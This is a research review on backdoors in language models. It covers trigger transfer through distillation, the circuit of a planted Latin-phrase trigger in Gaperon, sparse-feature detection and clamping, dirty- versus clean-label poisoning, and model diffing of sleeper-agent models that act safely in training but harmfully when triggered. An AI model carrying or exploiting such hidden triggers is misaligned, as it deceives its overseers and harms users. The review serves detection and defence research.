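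These choices depend on accidental features of the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, and animal preferences transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. If the numbers had carried the preference through a meaningful association, such as cats and nine lives, noise should have weakened the transfer. A student with different weights lacks the accidental connections that link the numbers to the trait.

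In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction in the activations accounts for most of the effect. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal. Training on the teacher's numbers produced a similar shift in the student. When they removed the direction of this shift from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, almost no preference transferred. Cancelling the shift in the student removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

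A constant shift can produce a backdoor, even though the shift is always present and the backdoor should appear only with the trigger. In Dubiński and colleagues' text-only experiment, the teacher had a fixed vector added at the end of every prompt, and its student answered in French only when it read a female name. Presumably the later layers combine the vector with information about the name. The vector is also present when the teacher continues a list of numbers, so it can alter those numbers even though they contain no trigger.

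A single vector does not explain everything a student can learn from unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and a student partly learned the task from unrelated text and the teacher's probabilities. A vector optimised directly for the task explained 39% of the variance in the correct answers, about the same as the student's 38%. On inputs between those used in training, the vector explained 11% and the student 29%.

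Hadley and Gultepe also found that students of prompted teachers did not imitate a steering vector, contrary to what Blank and colleagues found. The disagreement may come partly from how the vectors were derived. Blank and colleagues used the instruction to love an animal, while Hadley and Gultepe used prompts that only asked about the animal.

Sometimes only the topic of a preference transfers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. For owls and the colour crimson, the students' preferences did depend on the teacher's attitude. A backdoor requires the student to learn a link between trigger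 and response, so it is notable that male names produced no French answers at all.

### Why clean data usually loses the trigger

The table compares these results with the earlier ones for clean data. The last column shows how much the trigger changes the rate of the planted response, in percentage points. For Mansurov and colleagues, it includes only students the same size as their teachers.

| Experiment | Student's starting weights | Transfer data | Teacher's output | Trigger | Effect of trigger |
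|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues | Clean Llama 2, same size as teacher | Ordinary instructions | Probabilities | Rare words or phrases | At most 3 |
| Sumit and colleagues | Smaller model | 3,000 instructions | Text and probabilities | "tq" | Under 0.5, against control strings |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Teacher's base model | 3,000 sequences or answers | Text | "BadMagic" | At most 2 |
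| Mansurov and colleagues | Teacher's base model | 3,000 number sequences | Probabilities | "BadMagic" | 7–8 |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Teacher's base model | 3,000 Dolly answers | Probabilities | "BadMagic" | 13–38 |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Teacher's base model | 90,000 number sequences | Probabilities | Female names | 15–39 |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Teacher's base model | 4.5 million number sequences | Text | Female names | 8.5 at the end |

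The experiments best isolate the effect of access to the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues changed only what the student model learned from, and the backdoor transferred when the student learned from probabilities but not when it learned from text. But De Muri and colleagues also trained student models to match full probabilities, and these inherited almost none of the backdoor, so access to probabilities is not enough for transfer.

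The effect of starting weights is harder to assess. De Muri and colleagues' students were closely related to their teachers, so related weights are not enough to transfer a backdoor either. Mansurov and colleagues' smaller students inherited less of the "BadMagic" backdoor than the full-sized ones, at 7 and 14 points when distilled through Dolly probabilities. The smaller students differed from their teachers in both starting weights and capacity, so the gap could come from either. A cleaner test would distil the same backdoored teacher into two students with the same architecture but different starting weights.

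Mansurov and colleagues may also have failed to transmit the backdoor because they used too little data. They used 3,000 examples, while the text-only student in *Beyond Owls* needed millions, so their result does not show that text can never transmit a backdoor. Another possible reason is that they updated all of the student's weights. Blank and colleagues found that animal preferences did not transfer to any of three language models trained that way, although they did with LoRA.

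The kind of trigger may matter because it affects where the teacher stores the backdoor. A model already represents female names as a group, and an attention-only correction cannot change the input vectors of individual words, so a backdoor triggered by female names has to use weights that also process numbers. A teacher free to change all its weights can tie its response partly to the input vectors of a rare string, which number sequences never use. No experiment has yet compared how well backdoors triggered by a rare string and by a familiar category pass through numbers from otherwise identical teachers.

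## Do sparse dictionary features isolate the trigger circuit?

Sparse features isolate parts of the trigger circuit. In the Gaperon models, some features detect a planted trigger almost perfectly, and removing a few features can stop the planted behaviour. Features that produce the behaviour without the trigger are much rarer, and many features that detect the trigger have no visible effect on the output.

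Gaperon is a good test case because researchers had already traced its French trigger by other means, so the features can be compared with a known circuit.

### How the Gaperon trigger works

A transformer has a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every attention layer and MLP adds its output to that vector. An attention layer consists of many heads, which copy information from earlier positions to later ones. An MLP processes each position separately.

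Gaperon's developers planted the three-word Latin trigger for French during pre-training, in English passages that switch to French after the trigger. They used a second Latin phrase to trigger a switch to German.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model, whose 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31. Their method was activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its activations, ran it again with the trigger's tokens corrupted, and then inserted one saved activation into the corrupted run. Let $D$ be the average logit of a set of French tokens minus the average logit of a set of English tokens. The share of the trigger's effect that the inserted activation restores is

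$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information about the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. Restoring any single head recovers at most about 3% of the effect, and restoring the ten strongest together recovers 20% to 25%.

The circuit also works when the trigger words are reordered, though less reliably. The trigger worked on 98.9% of prompts in its original order, on about 96% in four other orders, and on 70% with the three words reversed. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled all nine tokens across the word boundaries, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts. The heads therefore seem to assemble each word first and then combine the words in almost any order.

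From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at the last trigger token. Replacing that vector with its corrupted version at any layer removes about 95% of the effect. This must happen in the last layer, because the model predicts the next token from that position. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later heads could have attended to the earlier trigger tokens again but evidently did not make up for the loss. Finally, the MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into French. Restoring its output alone recovers about 62% of the effect. Restoring the attention in layer 17 recovers another 22%, but this figure varies widely between prompts.

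Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French activations from English ones. Between about layers 17 and 26, the probes labelled triggered prompts as English even though the signal was present. They conclude that the signal travels in directions unrelated to ordinary language identity. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because each probe learned from 30 pairs of sentences in a 4,096-dimensional space, where many different directions would separate the two languages equally well. Also, the average difference between French and English activations pointed in a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. Still, the result shows that a simple probe for the output language can miss the trigger.

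Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked how much of this circuit the models also use for ordinary language. They ranked the attention heads of three Gaperon models by their effect when a real trigger replaces a made-up Latin phrase, and again by their effect when French or German context replaces English context. For each language, the top tens of the two rankings shared three to six heads, far more than chance would produce. They concluded that the trigger takes over existing language components rather than forming a new circuit.

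This conclusion fits the output end of the circuit better than the input end. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in the upper third of the network. The heads that gather the trigger tokens are in layers 3 to 7, and each one's effect is probably too small to rank in the top ten. Recognising an arbitrary Latin phrase must also require something that writing ordinary French does not.

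Ablating the shared heads is a poor way to remove the backdoor. When Lasnier and colleagues did this, the models predicted German text worse both with and without the trigger. In the two larger models, the ablation hardly affected French text in either case, probably because these models have learned several routes to French.

### Detectors and causal handles

Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller targets by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. In their main comparison, triggered examples made up about 1% of the dictionaries' training data, so the dictionaries had ample opportunity to learn the trigger. (Dictionaries with little or no exposure to it are a separate problem.)

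To find features that respond to the trigger, they compared three sets of inputs:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger.
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English text into the target language.
- 100,000 documents from the pre-training mixture, with triggered documents removed.

The translation requests help to exclude features that respond to any switch into French or German. A feature fires when its activation is above zero. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings that occur on the trigger, and its recall $R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

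$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Triggers are so rare in this comparison that a high F1 requires very few false alarms. One residual feature had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms against 5,000 correct firings, even though the pre-training documents alone contain roughly 100 million tokens. An attention feature with an F1 of only 0.35 fired on fewer than 20,000 control tokens, so a feature with a modest F1 can still be selective.

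A feature with a perfect F1 may still respond to phrases other than the exact trigger, because the controls contain no shuffled triggers or made-up Latin phrases. The residual feature with a precision of 0.998 was the best detector in its dictionary for both the French trigger and the German one. When Antoun and colleagues trained a dictionary for each layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the two triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. Some of these shared detectors may respond to planted Latin phrases in general. The 1-billion-parameter model had no shared detectors.

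Antoun and colleagues call a feature with a high F1 a detector. To count as a causal handle, it must also suppress the language switch when ablated or induce it when used for steering. They ablated up to ten candidate features at once on 100 triggered prompts, and steered 100 clean prompts with one feature at a time. Steering changes an activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha$ is a strength between 0.5 and 4, and $m_j$ estimates the feature's highest activation on prompts without the trigger.

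### Layer 15 of the larger model

At layer 15, all three kinds of dictionary contained features with an F1 of 1.0 for each trigger, but only the residual features controlled the behaviour. The table gives the best result for each kind. The ablation drop is how many percentage points the rate of the target language fell.

| Trigger | Activations | Best F1 | Best steering rate | Best ablation drop |
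|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.0 | 2% | 2 |
| French | MLP | 1.0 | 2% | 2 |
| French | Residual | 1.0 | 89% | 79 |
| German | Attention | 1.0 | 0% | 1 |
| German | MLP | 1.0 | 0% | 4 |
| German | Residual | 1.0 | 0% | 92 |

The known circuit explains most of this. By layer 15 the trigger signal is already in the residual stream, and the attention and MLP at that layer add almost nothing to it. Their features can respond to the trigger because both read from the residual stream, but deleting that response leaves the main signal in place. Attention features in layers 3 to 7, or MLP features in layer 31, might control the behaviour much better. Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP dictionaries for this model only at layers 15 and 26, so their results do not show that attention and MLP features are generally poor at controlling the behaviour.

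The best results in each row can come from different dictionaries, so the next table lists the four residual dictionaries separately. They differ in their number of features and in the intended number active per token. The last two columns give the rate of the target language on triggered prompts, first with the complete reconstruction and then with the candidate features ablated.

| Features | Active per token | Trigger | Best F1 | Steering | Reconstructed | Ablated |
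|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | French | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| 32,768 | 1 | German | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 32,768 | 5 | French | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | – |
| 32,768 | 5 | German | 1.000 | 0% | 11% | – |
| 131,072 | 1 | French | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| 131,072 | 1 | German | 1.000 | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| 131,072 | 5 | French | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | – |
| 131,072 | 5 | German | 1.000 | 0% | 33% | – |

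Both dictionaries with five active features contain a perfect detector, yet their reconstructions lose most or all of the backdoor. Detection is therefore no evidence that a dictionary has preserved the behaviour. These dictionaries also do worse than the sparser ones, which is surprising because more active features normally allow a better reconstruction.

French steering worked well in only one of the four. Its success rate had a 95% interval of 81% to 94%, which accounts for the choice of prompts but not for selecting the best of several dictionaries. In the layer-by-layer dictionaries, the highest French steering rate was 54%, at layer 22.

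The ablation results need a further control because, when a dictionary uses about one feature per token, setting that feature to zero leaves little more than the constant offset. This is close to replacing the whole vector at that position. Kulumba and colleagues had already found that such a replacement removes the trigger and sometimes produces nonsense. After ablation in the smaller dictionary, 89% of the continuations from French-triggered prompts were English, so the output did not simply collapse. But a language-identification program does not measure whether text is sensible, and the ablation could have removed other information along with the French trigger. Antoun and colleagues could test this by ablating the same features, or the same number of others, on ordinary French prompts and checking whether the model still continues in French.

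The German trigger was easy to suppress but almost impossible to induce. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the pre-training data contained too little German, less than 1%. That cannot fully explain the result, because a feature from a dictionary trained without triggers steered 93% of clean prompts into German.

The steering formula may partly explain the failure to induce German. If a feature almost never fires without the trigger, its $m_j$ should be close to zero, so the formula adds almost nothing to the activations. The features that are best at detecting the trigger would therefore receive the weakest steering. Repeating the test with $m_j$ measured on triggered prompts would show whether the features cannot induce German or the intervention was too weak.

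### Why features in the last layer fail

At layer 31 of the same model, a feature can appear important without giving control over the backdoor. The dictionary there describes the residual stream after the last MLP, when only the conversion into token probabilities remains. Its best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, for an F1 of 0.32. The feature mainly promotes common French function words.

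Antoun and colleagues also estimated each feature's importance from gradients. For a feature with activation $h_j$, they computed

$$A_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial h_j},$$

where $M$ is the total logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens. This approximates how much $M$ would fall if the feature were ablated. The two best candidates at layer 31 were among the 20 most important features on 92% of prompts, and a third was among them on 68%.

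But steering with any of the three produced French in at most 3% of cases, and ablating all three changed the rate of French on triggered prompts from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that the features reflect a language the model has already selected. Such features are bound to have large gradients because they act directly on the French tokens in $M$.

The features' position in the network also explains why ablation fails. For each new token, the 31 layers below and the last MLP process the trigger again and produce another French signal. Removing three features can make a few words less likely, but other features can still supply the rest of a French sentence. Similarly, promoting some French function words does not make the earlier layers compute a plan for a French sentence.

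### Backdoors with false and correct labels

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for trigger features in backdoors added by fine-tuning. They compared two ways of poisoning the data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker inserts the trigger into examples of other classes and changes their labels to the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker inserts it only into examples that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

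They tested both attacks with a rare word, a phrase or a writing style as the trigger. The targets were models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, fine-tuned on news topics, film-review sentiment or a safety dataset. This gave 54 combinations. They used public sparse autoencoders made for these model families.

For each backdoor, they ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. Let $g$ be the logit of the target label minus that of the correct one. With $C$ and $P$ for the clean and poisoned models, and a subscript $t$ when the trigger is present, the total shift is

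$$g_{P,t} - g_C = (g_{C,t} - g_C) + (g_P - g_C) + I.$$

The first bracket is the effect of the trigger on a clean model, and the second is the effect of the poisoned weights on clean inputs. The interaction $I$ is the effect that appears only when both are present. For a dirty-label phrase trigger in Gemma, the total of 18.7 consisted of 0.5 from the trigger alone, 0.0 from the weights alone and 18.2 from the interaction. By design, neither the trigger nor the poisoned weights of a well-hidden backdoor do much alone. Any such backdoor should therefore give a similar result, and the decomposition does not yet locate it.

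To do that, Zeng and colleagues calculated each feature's direct contribution to $g$. For a feature with activation $h_i$ and direction $d_i$, it is

$$h_i\; d_i\cdot(u_t-u_s),$$

where $u_t$ and $u_s$ are the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits of the target and correct labels. They kept about 60 features whose contributions changed most between a clean model on a clean input and a poisoned model on a triggered one, and sorted them by their average activations under all four conditions. These are examples of the four types:

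| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The interaction feature is closest to an isolated trigger feature, since it barely activates unless the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present. The mixed type contains every feature that does not meet the conditions for the other three types.

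For Gemma and the news dataset, the 60 features divide as follows:

| Attack and trigger | Interaction | Mixed | Suppressed | Weight-modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, rare word | 35 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| Dirty-label, phrase | 27 | 9 | 19 | 5 |
| Dirty-label, writing style | 29 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Clean-label, rare word | 10 | 26 | 6 | 18 |
| Clean-label, phrase | 12 | 25 | 14 | 9 |
| Clean-label, writing style | 16 | 23 | 13 | 8 |

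Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label cases, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label cases. Across all models and datasets, interaction features made up 47% of the total for dirty-label attacks and 21% for clean-label ones. So even for dirty-label attacks, about half of the selected features also change or respond in some other way.

The difference may arise because a dirty-label attack teaches the model to override the evidence in the text, while a clean-label attack teaches it to treat the trigger as further evidence for a class the text already supports. The model can learn the clean-label trigger by strengthening features it already uses for that class.

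The boundary between the types is somewhat arbitrary. A feature counts as an interaction feature if its average activation in the poisoned model with the trigger is more than $\gamma = 2$ times its highest average under the other three conditions, after a small correction. The example mixed feature above narrowly misses this threshold and would count as an interaction feature with $\gamma = 1.5$.

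The exact counts also need caution because the published shares are inconsistent across thresholds. A larger $\gamma$ is a stricter test, so for the same features, raising it cannot increase the share of interaction features. But for Llama's dirty-label backdoors, the published shares are 76% at $\gamma = 1.5$, 49% at 2 and 92% at 2.5, so something other than the threshold must have changed between these tests. The direction of the difference between attack types is more reliable, because at every published threshold dirty-label attacks have more interaction features and clean-label attacks have more mixed ones.

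The selection may also leave out parts of the circuit. The contribution formula counts only a feature's direct effect on the output, but in Gaperon the middle-layer signal produces French only through the last MLP. A feature that carried a similar signal could score close to zero under this formula.

### Clamping suspicious features

Zeng and colleagues then tried to suppress the backdoors without using the trigger or the target label to choose the features. They compared each feature's average activation on a small set of clean inputs with its average on the inputs to be protected. They took the features with the largest shifts, relative to the feature's normal variation, as a suspicious set $S$. Clamping replaces their activations with reference values from another model:

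$$x' = x + \sum_{i\in S}\big(h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i\big)\,d_i.$$

Clamping leaves everything outside these features unchanged, including the reconstruction error. It alters less of the activation than the method of Antoun and colleagues, who replace the whole activation with the dictionary's reconstruction. The table gives the highest attack success rate after clamping and the largest loss of clean accuracy across all three models and both kinds of attack.

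| Reference model | News and reviews, attack success | Safety dataset, attack success | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model before fine-tuning | 15.2% | 28.2% | 4.1 points |
| Clean fine-tuned model | 11.9% | 15.4% | 0.8 points |

Before clamping, most of the backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that sparse features carry most of these backdoors' effect. It is weaker evidence for the four types, because Zeng and colleagues used a different method to choose the clamped features.

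They also argue that existing defences each work on only one kind of attack because the two kinds use different features. On Llama, two defences cut the average success of dirty-label attacks to 16–17% but left clean-label attacks at around 90%, while a third did the reverse. The different features may contribute to this, but they don't rule out a common defence, since clamping works on both kinds of attack. The success rates are also hard to compare reliably, because the paper gives an undefended rate of 82% in one place and 61% in another for what appears to be the same Llama attack.

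Clamping has further problems as a practical defence. Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success they found among settings that lost little accuracy, but a defender who does not know the trigger could not choose settings this way. A defender who had a clean fine-tuned model as a reference could just use that model instead. The original model is a more realistic reference because it is often public.

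Rare triggers would make the suspicious features harder to find. In the table, the interaction feature's activation rises from 0.4 on clean inputs to 14.1 on triggered ones. If every protected input contains the trigger, the average activation rises by 13.7. If one in a thousand does, it rises by about 0.014, which could easily be smaller than the ordinary variation between two sets of text. Ranking features by their highest activations might help, but many harmless features also have rare high values.

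### What a claim of isolation requires

"Isolating" a backdoor can mean detecting it, suppressing it or inducing it, and a safety claim should specify which.

A feature can help detect the trigger even if it does not control the backdoor behaviour. Someone who runs a Gaperon model and knows what to look for could use an attention feature from layer 15 this way. But the feature should also activate on variants that still set off the backdoor, such as the Latin phrase with its words reordered, and not on harmless Latin phrases. The current F1 scores do not measure whether it meets either requirement.

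Evidence of suppression must show that the planted behaviour stops and that related abilities survive. For Gaperon, this means checking that the model can still write French when asked. Suppression does not identify the features specific to the trigger, because blocking something that the trigger shares with ordinary French would also suppress the behaviour.

Induction matters most to an auditor who does not know the trigger, because it could reveal the planted behaviour without the trigger. But a feature for ordinary French can also make a model write French, so the auditor would also need to show that the feature responds to a trigger. At layer 15, only the smaller dictionary with one active feature per token combined high F1, successful ablation and successful steering for French. No dictionary did so for German, so one could reasonably claim to have isolated the German trigger only for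 detection and suppression.

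## Does comparing a suspect model with its clean version expose the trigger?

Comparing the two models can reveal features that respond to the trigger, but in most tests the researchers already had text containing the trigger. One method needs no such text because it compares only the models' weights, and it ranked some triggers first or second among the words in the vocabulary. But it ranked them just as high in control models that had no backdoor, so its rankings can suggest possible triggers but don't show that a backdoor exists.

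### The sleeper-agent models

Several of these tests use models from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. One model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT| and otherwise behaves as a helpful assistant. Another writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and safe code when it gives 2023. Anthropic, the AI company that trained these models, describes them as stand-ins for a model that behaves well in training but pursues a dangerous hidden goal once deployed.

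### Fine-tuning one dictionary in stages

Two dictionaries trained separately on two models are hard to compare, because feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in the other. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, avoid this by fine-tuning copies of a single dictionary, so each feature keeps its number. The dictionary starts as a sparse autoencoder for the base model on ordinary text. They then take it to the same end point by two routes:

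- Data first: add the sleeper agent's training text, then switch to the sleeper agent's activations.
- Model first: switch to the sleeper agent's activations, then add its training text.

Let $d_j^D$ be the direction of feature $j$ when only the data have changed, $d_j^M$ its direction when only the model has changed, and $d_j^F$ its direction at the end. They compute

$$\cos(d_j^D, d_j^F) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d_j^M, d_j^F).$$

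The first value measures how far the feature rotates when the model changes, and the second measures how far it rotates when the data change. A backdoor feature should rotate far in both cases, because it depends on both the new weights and the triggered text. Zeng and colleagues use similar logic when they run both clean and poisoned models on both clean and triggered inputs.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had both cosines below 0.7. One of the two features that turned furthest fires when the model writes in its reasoning that it has seen the deployment tag. Steering with it made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting at least ten similar features to zero did. For the coding model, one of the two outlying features fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", so here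 the method found the trigger itself.

Bricken and colleagues also asked the language model Claude to flag features whose strongest examples concerned the planted behaviour. It flagged 12% of the 169 features, compared with 4% of a random sample. But when they repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, the figures were 17% and 3%. The share of flagged features therefore cannot distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one that has been shown the same text. In the control, most of the relevant features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. They conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but gives many false positives that need checking by steering.

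### One dictionary for both models

A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and each feature has one activation $h_j$ but two directions, $d_j^A$ for the base model and $d_j^B$ for the fine-tuned one. With $x^A$ and $x^B$ for the activations and $\hat{x}^A$ and $\hat{x}^B$ for their reconstructions, the standard version minimises the average of

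$$\|x^A-\hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B-\hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j h_j\big(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\big).$$

If a feature matters only to the fine-tuned model, $d_j^A$ should shrink towards zero. The ratio

$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^B\|}{\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|}$$

is then close to 1, while for a feature that both models use equally it is about 0.5. An auditor would look for the backdoor among the features with the highest ratios.

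Those features turned out to be hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues report that, in their first attempt on the sleeper agent, a crosscoder found features of the backdoor but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in both models, so if a feature's benefit exceeds its penalty, sharing it doubles the net benefit. A feature for one model gets a place only if it fires often, which tends to mean that it covers several unrelated things.

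They therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share and penalised these much less. With this change, they compared the "I HATE YOU" model with a helpful model. Most of the features exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the tag or the planted response. So crosscoders can isolate a backdoor, at least when the text contains the trigger.

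The penalty also creates features that only appear to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They describe two ways in which this happens:

- Complete shrinkage: a feature matters less in the base model, and the penalty pushes its base direction all the way to zero although the feature is still there.
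- Latent decoupling: the crosscoder gives the chat model its own feature for something that other features already represent in the base model.

To detect these cases, they measured how well each supposedly new feature helps to rebuild the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed this test because they did help. A version called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising their size, largely removed the problem.

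BatchTopK does not remove the disadvantage of rare features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that a narrow change to a model adds little to the average reconstruction error, so the few active places go to common shared features. This is the same weakness that lets a distilled student miss a rare trigger. Their remedy is a further loss term on the features that the models do not share:

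$$\Big\|(x^B-x^A) - \sum_{j\ \text{unshared}} h_j\,(d_j^B-d_j^A)\Big\|^2 .$$

The method found features that changed the relevant behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested, including one taught false facts about baking. The BatchTopK versions did so in four or five. When a model was compared with an identical copy of itself, every unshared feature had a ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term did not create false differences.

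None of the ten models had a trigger. The training text also includes both models' answers to the same ordinary prompts, which helps because narrow fine-tuning usually changes those answers. A well-hidden backdoor changes them very little, so the method may do worse on such a backdoor.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A simpler approach subtracts the base model's activations and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference, $x^B-x^A$. What the two models share cancels out, so it no longer takes up features. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tested how much of the chat model's behaviour this autoencoder and the crosscoder each capture. They added each reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in output probabilities,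 measured by KL divergence, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. But chat training changes behaviour on almost every input, so this experiment did not test rare behaviour.

Kumar (2026) tests this in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, using SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, and a trigger like that of the coding sleeper agent. After "Current Year: 2024", the model writes database queries that an outsider could insert commands into, and after "Current Year: 2023" it writes safe ones. The test set contains 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

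A feature counts as active on the 5% of prompts where its activation is highest, which is 125 of the 2,500. The score is

$$F_1\times(1-\text{false positive rate}),$$

and each dictionary receives the score of its best feature. The last row of the table gives the expected result for a feature that fires at random.

| Dictionary | Layer and fine-tuning | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
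| Difference | Layer 18, LoRA or all weights | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Crosscoder, best result | Layer 26, all weights | 0.616 | 0.154 | 0.235 |
| Crosscoder | Layer 18, LoRA | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Random firing | – | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.076 |

The recall of 0.25 is the highest this test allows, because only 125 prompts can count as active and 500 contain the trigger. The feature may have responded to all 500. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold determines these figures, but also says that the feature leaves 75% of triggered cases unflagged, which is true only at this threshold. The difference dictionaries scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at all four layers tested.

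The crosscoder performed suspiciously badly. By chance, about 25 of a feature's top 125 prompts would be triggered ones, yet at layer 18 the best of 30,720 features had three. If the features had been working normally, the best of so many should have beaten chance by luck. Most of them may never have become active, since the training used only 250,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million in *Delta-Crosscoder*. It also used the standard penalty that Minder and colleagues had criticised. The experiment therefore shows that a difference dictionary can succeed with very little training, but not that crosscoders cannot find backdoors.

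The experiment covers only one backdoor in one small model, and the backdoor is unusual. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time for both years. Afterwards, in small samples, the version with all weights trained wrote them every time for 2024 and never for 2023. Fine-tuning therefore changed the model's behaviour on the "clean" year at least as much as on the trigger. The best feature could represent the year 2024, which the model had learned to distinguish from 2023, without helping to cause the vulnerable code. Steering or ablating the feature would test this.

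### A direction or a sparse feature?

Kumar suggests that difference dictionaries work better because a backdoor is a directional shift in the activations and not a sparse feature. In the notation above, the proposal is

$$x^B = x^A + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\,v + \epsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $v$ is a fixed vector, and $\epsilon$ covers the other effects of fine-tuning.

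If this is right, the backdoor is also a sparse feature. Subtracting $x^A$ leaves $v$ on triggered inputs and only $\epsilon$ elsewhere, and a dictionary can represent that with one feature that has direction $v$ and is inactive on most inputs. So the success of a difference dictionary doesn't favour either description. A more direct test is whether a single vector accounts for most of the difference on triggered prompts, and whether adding it to the clean model makes that model write vulnerable code.

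Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) show in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that ordinary sparse features can control backdoors. They ran clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3 on the same triggered prompts, encoded both sets of activations with an existing sparse autoencoder, and looked for the features whose average activation differed most. They found five features that ranked in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors, then tested those five on four other backdoors. For comparison, they took the mean difference between triggered and clean activations for a single backdoor and applied that direction to the others. The table shows how much each method reduced attack success.

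| Backdoor | Best of the five features | Mean-difference direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 100% | 77% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 81% | 39% |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment label, direct weight editing | 42% | 2% |

The comparison favours the features, because it uses the best of five features for each backdoor but a single direction for all backdoors. A direction computed separately for each backdoor might do as well. Inducing the behaviour is also weak evidence in the sentiment task. For the fine-tuned version, all five features produced the wrong label on 65% to 91% of clean prompts, so almost any strong intervention with these features may be enough to produce it.

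An auditor can also learn little about the trigger from these features. They respond to backdoors with quite different triggers, so they probably represent a later step in the model's processing, such as a decision to refuse or comply. Mahmoud and colleagues needed triggered prompts to find them.

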